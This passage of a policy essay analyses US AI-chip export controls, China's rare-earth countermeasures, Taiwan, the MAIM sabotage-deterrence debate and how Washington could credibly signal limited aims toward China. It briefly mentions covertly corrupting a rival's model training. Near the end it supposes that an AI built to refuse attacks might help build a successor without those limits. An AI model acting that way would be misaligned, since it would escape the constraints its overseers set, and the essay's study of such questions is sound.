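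China took ten days to answer the 50% rule in 2025. As of 5 December 2026, nineteen days after the remote-access rule, it does not appear to have carried out its threat. It may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants, or saving its reply for the talks on extending the truce. Beijing may also not want to spoil the progress the two governments had made in talks on AI safety.

### Does Washington have escalation dominance?

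A state has escalation dominance if it can win at every higher level of a conflict, so its opponent has no reason to escalate. Allen wrote in 2023 that the Biden administration believed it had this advantage in technology controls. He argued that China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. If China withheld rare earths, other countries could open mines and refineries far more easily than China could replace the West's chipmaking machines.

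He may well be right about the long run, but the crisis of 2025 depended on what would happen within weeks, because a carmaker with a month's supply of magnets could not wait for a refinery that would open in 2028.

McGuire, speaking shortly before the October confrontation, still thought the United States had more leverage. Chinese phone makers depend on TSMC for advanced chips, and TSMC makes them with American technology. Many cars from BYD, China's biggest maker of electric vehicles, use such chips in driver-assistance systems. Washington could have cut off the chips until the magnets arrived, then restored the supply. It could also have shut Chinese banks out of the dollar system. McGuire says the Biden administration quietly let Beijing know it had such options. In his view, the United States lost that advantage because it was unwilling to use these options or even talk about them.

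Even if McGuire is right about the damage, the side that suffers less can still give in first. Suppose the United States loses 10 units a month from a magnet shortage and 5 from its own retaliation, for a total of 15, while China loses 2 from the shortage and 20 from the retaliation, for a total of 22. If an American president will accept a total loss of 30 and China's leaders will accept 110, Washington gives in after two months, while Beijing could have lasted five. These figures are invented, but American presidents can face pressure from voters, carmakers and the stock market within days.

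Neither side clearly dominated in 2025. Each could make the other stop a new offensive but not dismantle its main defences. Washington retaliated in May by restricting exports of software and engine parts, then lifted those restrictions, and those on the H20 chip, to get magnets. In October it threatened further measures, then suspended a rule already in force. But China suspended its own worldwide rules, and three years of retaliation had not persuaded Washington to abandon the core of the chip controls.

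This stalemate weakens the case that China is cornered. A government with strong leverage can bargain, so it has less need to take big risks. But a future American effort to remove that leverage by building mines and magnet factories outside China could make the rivalry more dangerous for a time. If Beijing expected to lose its strongest source of leverage by 2030, it would have some reason to use it sooner.

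### How Washington reacted to being cut off

The rare-earth controls also made the United States a target of export restrictions. China's commerce ministry said in October 2025 that its rules were not a ban, that they protected national security, and that civilian buyers who met the requirements would get licences. American officials were not reassured, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the rules a "global supply-chain power grab". Trump said the rules had come as a surprise, although his administration had extended the Entity List to thousands of subsidiaries ten days before China announced them.

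US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Financial Times that the controls showed how weak China's economy was, and that Beijing wanted to pull everyone else down with it. China signed a truce three weeks later. Bessent may have been speaking for effect, but his remark shows how easily an official can mistake an opponent's bargaining for desperation, especially when he considers his own side's measures routine.

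American behaviour was calmer than the language. Washington threatened, negotiated and looked for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. China had responded to the loss of chips in much the same way, by working around it and matching it where possible. The rare-earth shortage affected fighter jets and missiles as well as cars, yet it led to a bargain rather than a military threat.

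Still, the comparison probably makes the argument for calm look stronger than it is. The United States was the stronger military power and could expect to replace Chinese magnets within several years, so nobody in Washington had reason to think that a shortage of dysprosium would leave the country permanently at China's mercy.

### Why leaky controls are a poor test

China has never been completely cut off from the technology Washington restricts. While it was responding so mildly, its companies could still rent, smuggle or stockpile much of it. McGuire said in 2025 that China was using up its reserves of high-bandwidth memory and made very little of its own. He also said that Chinese factories not covered by the restrictions could still buy large numbers of foreign tools. A policy that closed all of these routes would take away much more than the 2022 rules did in practice.

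China's mild responses so far cannot show how close it is to a limit. In the earlier example, where a gamble is worth 0.14, a leader does not gamble when his position is worth 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An observer who saw him stay calm all three times as pressure grew might expect him to stay calm at 0.1 too, but he would gamble, because 0.1 is less than 0.14.

Leaks in the export controls also affect which response makes sense for Beijing. As long as Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Beijing has little to gain from a damaging confrontation over them. If the renting stops, confrontation becomes more attractive, even to leaders who are not desperate. And if Chinese leaders have been calm because their officials tell them Huawei is about to catch up, they could become alarmed when it fails to do so.

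China would also have reasons to remain restrained. It would keep its own chip industry and the chips it already has, and Washington could still threaten China's banks and other trade. Judging by its record, Beijing would probably first restrict mineral exports much more severely, which could shut factories around the world but would leave room for a deal.

A first test of whether Beijing will keep bargaining may come early in 2027. The truce expires on 10 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences. If Beijing brought back its worldwide rare-earth rules and offered to suspend them again in return for those licences, it would be bargaining as it did in 2025. But if it cut off magnets and refused to say what would restore them, its behaviour over the last four years would be a much less reliable guide to what it might do next.

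## How denial of chips could lead to armed attack

China has answered American controls with licences, tariffs and blacklists rather than force. The loss of chips would lead Chinese leaders to attack only if they had a military option that they thought would improve their position. China could act against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, or sabotage or bomb the American data centres that use them. American strikes on Chinese data centres are also a danger, because at least one former American official wants Washington to consider them.

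### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's leading chips, mostly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own and has threatened to take by force. Many Taiwanese hope that the factories protect them, an idea known as the silicon shield. A war would probably stop production and hurt China's economy as much as anyone's, so Beijing has a reason to hold back. In another version of the idea, other countries need the chips too badly to let China attack.

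In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of the 2023 report *Silicon Triangle*, Matthew Pottinger doubts that Beijing fears the shield. But Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, thinks preserving China's dependence on foreign chips could help restrain it. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would let most chips flow to China but restrict the machines and parts for making them. He compares this to stopping a country from becoming OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, without cutting off its oil. He suggests limiting sales of the power supplies, vacuum systems and magnets that Chinese toolmakers were buying from American, European and Japanese firms. He also wants to restrict equipment for making older chips, which go into cars and weapons. Xi Jinping would then have to expect a severe chip shortage if he started a war.

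Xi has reasoned similarly. Pottinger quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, to deter others from cutting off its supplies. The rare-earth licences of 2025 showed how this could work.

China's dependence on foreign chips deters it from attacking only if the chips keep coming while it stays at peace. Schelling thought a coercive threat needed this kind of assurance. Limits on chipmaking tools preserve the assurance, but limits on chips impose part of the penalty in advance. In November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, so China would no longer lose that supply by invading Taiwan. Policy in 2026 is a little closer to Pottinger's design, since Washington allows some H200 sales while Congress considers tighter limits on tools. However, Beijing has limited its purchases, which leaves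 China less dependent than he wanted.

### If China has no chips to lose

If access to Taiwan's chips helps to keep the peace, taking it away should make war more likely. A cut-off might even give Beijing a reason to attack, because it could then deny the United States chips that China cannot have. For chip controls to cause a war in this way, four things would have to be true:

1. The controls have already taken most of the chips that China would lose in a war.
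2. The fear of losing those chips was restraining Beijing.
3. Closing Taiwan's factories would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, for long enough to matter.
4. Chinese leaders think this gain, added to whatever else they want from Taiwan, is worth a war.

The controls block only some chip sales to China. Chinese companies still buy phone and car chips from TSMC, and China imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year. A war would endanger those imports and much of its other trade.

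There is little evidence that chips were restraining Beijing. Pottinger judged them unlikely to be a primary factor for or against an invasion. The timing of China's military exercises tends to support him, because three large exercises around Taiwan each followed a political event. China held the first in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The others came in 2024, in May after President Lai Ching-te took office and in October after he gave a National Day speech. But China would lose far more in a war than in an exercise, so its leaders might give chips more weight when deciding whether to invade.

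The claim that closing the factories would hurt the United States more is stronger. American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, while China would keep its own factories, at least at first. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Suppose the United States has 120 units of compute and China has 10, and that after an attack China can add 5 a year while the United States can add none. The American lead would fall from 12:1 to 6:1 in two years. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict controls and weak Chinese chip output, the lead would instead widen to 17:1 by 2030. The attack would stop China from falling further behind, but China would still have far less compute for years. It would also lose the Taiwanese-made chips that its companies now rent or smuggle, and the United States might bomb its factories in return.

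An example with invented numbers shows how chips might affect the decision to go to war. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100, has a 40% chance of winning it, and expects a war to do 60 in harm whatever the result, plus 10 from losing access to chips. Invading is then worth 40 − 60 − 10, or −30. If Washington has already cut off the chips, Beijing no longer has them to lose, and the value rises to −20. If crippling American AI is worth another 15 to Beijing, the value rises to −5, which is still negative, so Beijing stays at peace.

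At a 60% chance of success, invading would be worth −10 to China if it could still buy the chips, and 15 if it had lost access to them and wanted to deny them to the United States. Chips could therefore tip the decision if Beijing was already close to invading for other reasons. This is consistent with Rendall and colleagues' judgement that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

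Beijing could also bomb the factories without invading. That would be easier, but it would start a war, perhaps with the United States, without gaining the island. Capturing the factories in working order is even less realistic. Some Chinese nationalists have talked of nationalising TSMC, but Pottinger points out that the plants would struggle without their Taiwanese staff and daily support from foreign suppliers. Foreign companies would also be unlikely to trust the plants with new chip designs after an invasion.

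### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A state that could not get enough chips might try to stop its rival from using them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. If each side knows that the other can sabotage its project, for example by secretly corrupting the training of a model, neither should try to race for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think the AI powers are already in it, and want governments to make it more stable.

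The strategy combines this threat with chip controls and efforts to keep the United States competitive. The controls are aimed at people whom sabotage may not deter. A government has data centres to lose, but a terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon may have none. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which defends the strategy, distinguishes between denying compute to terrorists and denying it to powerful states. It says the latter is worth considering, but that the strategy focuses on rogue states and non-state groups.

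In practice, keeping chips from terrorists is hard to separate from keeping them from China, because a system that tracks chips closely enough to do the first can also help do the second. Strict controls on China would also weaken deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is supposed to stop either side from getting too far ahead, whereas the American controls aim to keep China behind. With fewer data centres, China would have less to lose from an exchange of sabotage and more reason to start one.

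Chip controls would lead to Chinese sabotage only if Chinese leaders believed that American AI was about to threaten their survival. They would also have to reach this conclusion in time to act, be able to delay American AI development long enough to help them, and expect to survive the American response.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work. Mazarr has since restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

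Fear of retaliation could also deter an attacker who had the means. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, a category they take to include cyberattacks. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

The most awkward objection to MAIM is that, as Rehman and colleagues observe, a government that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme an enemy destroys. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and a government has a 20% chance of finishing before saboteurs stop it. Racing is then worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the government races.

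The threat works better if the target can keep something by complying. If the government could have an ordinary AI industry worth 30 by staying below an agreed limit, and would lose that industry in an attack, it would do better to stop at the limit. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend something like this. They would tie the threat to especially risky steps, above all fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They add that a government determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

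Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. This may be a fair moral argument, but it won't calm a rival in the spiral Jervis described.

### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a state can see missiles coming and knows who launched them. AI projects, by contrast, could be underground or spread over many sites. A rival that could see the data centres might still be unable to tell how dangerous the models inside were. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), also worries about governments that cannot see how far a rival has got.

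Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading AI projects are easy to find for now. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide underground, and most of the companies that run them have poor security. They also point out that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM, but this does not make detection easier.

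Detection must also come early enough for a rival to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a two-country agreement to hold back on AI, finds that growing compute shortens the time in which one side can still respond to evidence of cheating. Suppose a country needs 12 months to turn a breakthrough into a decisive lead, and its rival needs five months to discover the breakthrough and four more to respond. The rival has three months to spare. If more compute cuts the 12 months to eight, the rival is a month late. A government that expected to be late might act on weaker evidence, which would raise the risk of attacking a project that posed no real threat.

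### A line that nobody can see

AI improves in small steps, whereas a nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that the United States had gone too far. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with large gains in some fields and few in others, so there may never be one moment that justifies a war. He and his colleagues warned that rivals who watched each other for such a moment could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

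Hendrycks and Khoja think vague limits can still deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a rival that it was approaching the limit.

The comparison with the power grid gives the argument limited support. An attacker knows when it is attacking a power grid, and everyone notices a blackout, but an AI company may not know exactly when its research has become fully automated, and its rivals know even less. The limit would have to fall somewhere on Rhodium Group's spectrum of self-improvement, which has no obvious dividing points. A small act of sabotage meant as a warning could also look like the start of a larger attack.

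The two sides also disagree about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. The critic David Abecassis fears it could happen within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If they are right, rivals would have time to respond, but Chinese leaders would still have to accept that automated research was dangerous. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of severe disadvantage approaching. If that remains true, China has little reason to sabotage American AI, whatever it thinks about the chip controls.

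Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Chip controls, better protection against spies and fortified data centres each remove one of the milder ways for a weaker state to avoid falling behind. Each measure may make sense alone, but together they could leave that state with war as the only option that seemed likely to work.

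China is not in that position. Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In a reply to their essay, a defender of MAIM counts such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft would also be far safer than bombing.

### How much time an attack would buy

A 2026 model estimates how long attacks on computing hardware would delay a country's progress to superintelligence. It combines forecasts of chip supply with a model of how quickly AI research improves algorithms. It varies how much of the country's compute an enemy destroys, whether the enemy also hits the chip supply chain, and whether the attacks continue.

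Destroying even 90% of a country's current compute has little effect in the model, because the country soon installs far more. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to have 200 in a year and 400 in two years. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country still adds the 100 and then the 200 it had planned, so it has 310 units after two years. If it planned to double its total again in the third year, it adds 400 units that year and reaches 400 less than three months late.

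Attacks on chip factories work better than attacks on data centres because they stop the target country from replacing the chips it loses. In the model, the longest delay from hitting the supply chain is nearly ten times the longest from hitting the largest data centres alone. But attacks on the supply chain work best early, before there is strong evidence of dangerous AI, because by the time that evidence appears the target may already have installed most of the chips it needs. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model gains more than three years of delay, even if the attacker keeps destroying new data centres as they open.

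The defender can also give its surviving chips to its leading AI developer. If the developer receives nine tenths of them and uses them all for research, this nearly cancels the delay from a single large attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the developer could end up with more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore speed up the American project, which weakens the case that Beijing would attack the island to hold back American AI.

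These results depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centres on schedule, although private investors might not want to fund them after missiles had destroyed several. It also assumes that AI speeds up its own development, which makes lost hardware matter less. It leaves out other kinds of damage, such as corrupted models or the loss of key researchers. If these assumptions are wrong, an attack could cause a longer delay.

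By the model's estimates, an attacker would also have to destroy several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power to cause a useful delay. That would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost impossible for China, which has more targets to hit and less ability to strike at long range. Iran's drones damaged data centres in 2026, but these were in nearby Gulf states that have no nuclear weapons.

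These estimates also matter for the prisoner's dilemma that Root described, because the appeal of sabotage depends on how much it achieves. If bombing delays a rival by only a year or two and risks nuclear war, it is a poor choice for both sides. Covert cyberattacks remain more plausible, though nobody knows how much they would delay a large AI project.

### An American case for considering strikes

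In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report assumes that AGI is close or already exists, and does not predict when it will arrive. It uses what it calls "informed speculation" to consider how the United States and China would behave.

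One of Stokes's recommendations is an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options he discusses include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had succeeded. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, the French site Developpez quotes him calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He is asking officials to plan for a possible emergency, and this is a think-tank proposal rather than American policy.

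Parts of the report weaken the case for strikes. It says that AGI does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never, and that the first country to build AGI might fail to turn it into wealth and military power. Washington would therefore be risking war to prevent an advantage that might never appear. The report also recommends talks with China, and says their prospects improved after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

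Some coverage made the proposal sound more immediate, including Wilkins (2026), which was headlined *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A Chinese-language news site in Canada acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such attacks openly would poison the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in future.

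A strike of this kind would fit Burdette and Demelash's expectation that a state is more likely to attack to protect its own lead than to end a rival's. It would also undermine one reason for China to stay calm, which is that American controls should worry it less if it makes enough of its own chips. The report recommends both keeping American technology out of Chinese AI and preparing to intervene if China gets close to AGI anyway. If Beijing thought that was Washington's policy, it would expect to suffer whether it fell behind or caught up, much like the Fool in Pauly's example.

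### Making attacks less useful

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to reduce the value of an attack instead of threatening one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend making American AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to get the United States through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, even if another country gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

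Like Mazarr, they draw on the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr uses it to explain why he rejects MAIM. He argues that nuclear peace depended on weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither side could gain by attacking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable to attack. He proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI, and protects its infrastructure and society.

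*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that Washington commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals American models or attacks AI infrastructure. A classified plan would contain the details, and a public warning would be deliberately less specific. China might take the warning seriously because the penalties would be less dangerous for Washington to carry out than a military attack.

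Hendrycks and Khoja object that protecting data centres too heavily could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A rival that was about to lose its ability to sabotage the project might attack before the defences were finished. This would be a serious danger if sabotage could reliably stop an AI project. If sabotage could cause only a short delay, China would lose less when the United States protected its data centres, and would have less reason to attack first.

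Resilience could reassure China more if it protected what keeps the Chinese state safe. If China were confident that its nuclear weapons and military communications would survive an attack by a much more capable AI, it could fall behind in compute without expecting to lose its independence. Beijing would have to build most of that protection itself, but Washington could help by restraining its use of its own AI, the approach of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

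Parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict with each other. He wants the United States to be open about its intentions and learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, but he suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system. If China did the same, each country would be better protected against attack but less able to check what the other was building.

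## How a state can signal limited aims, and whether it is believed

Better defences would make China safer whatever Washington intended. Washington could also try to persuade Beijing that its aims are limited. It might say that it wants to keep the best AI chips out of Chinese hands but does not want to cripple the Chinese economy or bring down the Communist Party. A hostile government would say the same, so Beijing has to decide how far to trust an American promise.

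### Threats that need promises

In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock each one. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly uses the case in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* to show that a threat can fail when it comes without a believable promise. Nobody doubted the hackers could keep the files locked, but victims saw no reason to think paying would get them back, and the hackers did in fact make little effort to restore anything.

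Preparing to carry out a threat can make the threat more credible but make it harder to keep the promise to hold back if the other side complies. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma. In May 1940 a German commander surrounding Rotterdam threatened to bomb the city unless it surrendered, and he had the raid prepared so that the Dutch would believe him. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs.

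Laws, like bombers, can make a threat more credible but weaken the assurance that the pressure will stop if the other state complies. When Congress imposed sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election, it also limited the president's power to lift them. This made the sanctions more likely to last if Russia didn't change its behavior, but also less likely to end if it did.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, gives three success rates for American threats: 18%, 29% and 31%. Pauly thinks weak assurances explain many of the failures, though he accepts that some demands were too big.

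Pauly suggests three remedies. A government can attach a separate penalty to each demand, so that a target that gives way on one issue gets relief on that issue. It can restrain or buy off others who might punish the target even if it complies. And if the target fears that a concession will expose its secrets, the government can reveal how much it already knows, as Washington and London did with Libya.

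In the chip dispute, Washington has complaints about Chinese trade practices, spying and human rights as well as concerns about AI. If any of these complaints could lead to new chip rules, Beijing would learn little from a promise about AI. It would also learn little from a president's promise if Congress could pass tighter rules of its own.

Pauly also notes that relief from sanctions is harder to promise than restraint in using force. Sanctions are usually in place during negotiations, so the government imposing them must promise to lift them, whereas a government that has not yet attacked need only promise to keep holding back. He suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, so that they end unless renewed. A chip rule could have an expiry date too. A promise not to extend the controls to new products is more like a promise not to attack, because Washington could keep it by doing nothing.

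The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes coercive assurance, the conditional promise Schelling described, from general reassurance, which aims to make two states less threatening to each other regardless of what either demands. The chip controls come with no demand, so Washington would have to offer general reassurance, which is harder to make believable because it covers so much.

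### Cheap talk and four kinds of cost

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. When American officials describe their controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, the description alone is cheap talk.

Such statements can still be informative if the speaker concedes something by making them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the United States admitted in the 1960s that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Similarly, an official who said that Washington did not mind China making older chips would give up some of his ability to object when China made them.

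A state is more likely to be believed if its signal is costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies the costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on its later actions. The chip-control examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Chip-control example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None, the money is gone | Washington builds an office to approve ordinary chip sales to China quickly |
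| Instalment | Later | None, the bills still come | Washington commits to staffing that office for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Japan and the Netherlands will drop their limits on chipmaking tools if Washington widens its controls |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Washington leaves a deposit in a neutral country and gets part of it back each year that it keeps to its limits |

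To test whether people respond to these costs, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, one of which had threatened war. Each person learned that the threat involved one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

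Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs of 10 made the threat more believable than no cost did, but costs of 2 did not. A reducible cost helped even at 2, perhaps because respondents could see that the country would get its money back by following through.

Quek tested threats. If promises work the same way, Washington would gain little from small gestures, such as granting a few extra licences, unless keeping its word would let it recover what it gave up. But there are good reasons to think that promises are harder to make believable.

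### Why it is easier to look tough than harmless

A state can look tough by buying weapons, and if it really is willing to fight, their usefulness offsets part of their cost. Looking harmless usually requires a state to give up something it would like to keep. Yoder argues that this discourages honest governments from sending strong signals of goodwill, so they send weak ones that a hostile government can easily copy.

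Washington could best show that it did not want a permanent lead in AI by selling China enough chips to close the gap. But even an American government that worried only about Chinese weapons would dislike that idea, because the chips could help to design them. It would probably offer something smaller, and Beijing would learn little about American aims from the offer.

Reassurances are also harder to judge when a state's actions fit more than one motive. In the 1930s Nazi Germany claimed that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans, which was plausible for a while because its early moves fitted both that aim and a much larger one. Beijing has similar difficulty judging the motive for a chip rule that could serve a military, commercial or political purpose. A state making threats has less reason to hide its motives, since it wants its opponent to know exactly which concession it is after.

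Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. He suggests, among other things, that the worried state take limited precautions whatever its rival says, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. For China, that could mean continuing to build its own chips and protect its nuclear forces whatever Washington promised. American officials would then have to avoid treating those precautions as proof that their promises had failed.

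### Promising not to use an overwhelming lead

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, considers the hardest promise of this kind to make believable. If AI were going to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, Washington would have to convince Beijing in advance that it would not use that advantage, or Beijing might attack first.

Patell and Guest's "power-shift problem" is a form of the commitment problem that Fearon described, because the United States would have to keep its promise after becoming far stronger than it is today. A penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

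The type-shift problem is that a government that sincerely promises restraint may later abandon it, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders change their minds when domination becomes possible. Suppose Beijing completely trusts the current US president but thinks each new administration has a 20% chance of abandoning the promise. Beijing would then put the chance that the promise survives three changes of administration at only 51%.

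These problems are especially bad for sunk costs, as an example based on the paper's model shows. Suppose a preventive war by China would inflict a loss of 30 on the United States. A restrained American government wants only to avoid that war, while an aggressive one also expects to gain 50 by dominating China later. If incurring a sunk cost would persuade Beijing not to attack, the restrained government would accept a cost of up to 30 and the aggressive one up to 80. Beijing would learn nothing from a cost of 20, because both would accept it. A cost of 40 would indicate that the government was aggressive, since a restrained one would not accept it.

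Tying hands works differently because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. If an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating China, a penalty of 20 still leaves it 30 ahead, but a penalty of 60 makes keeping its promise the better choice. With the larger penalty, Beijing would be safe even though it would not know whether the government was aggressive. The power-shift problem returns if AI raises the gain from domination to 500, because the penalty would then have to exceed 500.

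It is hard to see who would penalize the United States for breaking a promise to Beijing. American voters might not punish the president if the country came out ahead, and other governments might no longer be strong enough to try.

A state could also signal limited aims through a reducible cost, which would not depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise to limit its aims, the host could seize or destroy them. Like the Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, the United States would rely on machines that somebody else could switch off. It would be hard to decide how many chips would be enough and to stop a very powerful America from taking them back, though America would at least have to deal with the host and the rival at the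 same time.

The strongest option is a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes the forbidden act impossible instead of just discouraging it. Developers might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to help overthrow a foreign state whoever gives the order. If Beijing were sure that such a guarantee would work, it would not need to trust anyone's intentions.

Nobody knows how a state could guarantee to a rival that its AI systems would refuse to attack. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. To trust such a guarantee, Beijing would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to attack anyone could still make scientific discoveries that helped people attack, or help build a successor without the same limits.

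Smaller steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, or fuller reports on secret weapons that AI helped design. Patell and Guest warn that new rules about such weapons could alarm Beijing by suggesting that the weapons are coming.

Companies would have to take some of these steps, but they could still affect what Beijing thinks of Washington. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A company's boast about dominating the world with AI could therefore undo some of diplomats' efforts to signal limited aims.

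### When partial reassurance is enough

These objections are most damaging when Beijing is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming lead and expects it to use that lead. In practice, Beijing is likely to be unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States would gain it, and what Washington would do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that, given this uncertainty, promises may need to change Beijing's estimate only slightly.

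Suppose China's leaders value their country's independence at 100 and the losses they expect from a preventive war at 40. They would fight if they thought the chance of losing their independence was above 40%. If they were certain that the United States would gain an overwhelming lead, and thought there was a 70% chance that it would use that lead against them, Washington would have to lower that estimate to below 40% to avoid war.

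If Beijing thought the United States had only a 60% chance of gaining such a lead, the overall danger would be 60% of 70%, or 42%. Washington could then prevent the war with a promise that reduced the 70% to 65%, which would bring the overall danger down to 39%. The same promise would fail if Beijing came to see the lead as 90% likely because of American progress, since the danger would rise to about 59%. Washington would therefore have to keep strengthening its promises as its AI improved.

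A promise may not have to last forever either. If Beijing expects to catch up within ten years, it only needs to believe it will be safe until then.

Yoder reports that formal models support part of this argument. When power is shifting, partly believable signals can still prevent all-out preventive war between states whose goals are compatible. But they often fail to prevent costly competition short of war, so Washington might avoid the worst outcome and still face an angry, heavily armed rival.

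Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects also relies on partial reassurance. He suggests that Washington make the promise its official doctrine, and that the two governments work together on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the promises as a base for other measures.

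A pledge of this kind would address the fear that American missiles or hackers might destroy Chinese data centres, but it would do less about the fear of falling permanently behind. Beijing could also argue that Washington was already obstructing its progress through export licensing. Washington would therefore have to specify whether the pledge covered export controls. If it did, Washington would have to give up much of its present policy. Otherwise, Beijing would still face the restriction that had originally worried it.

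### The pledge not to invade Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal, blockaded the island and prepared to invade it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles after Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

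Pauly thinks the pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more than the missile trade, which many historians emphasise. He cites research in Russian archives which found that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October without the trade. Jervis also believed the pledge would have been enough, though Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view.

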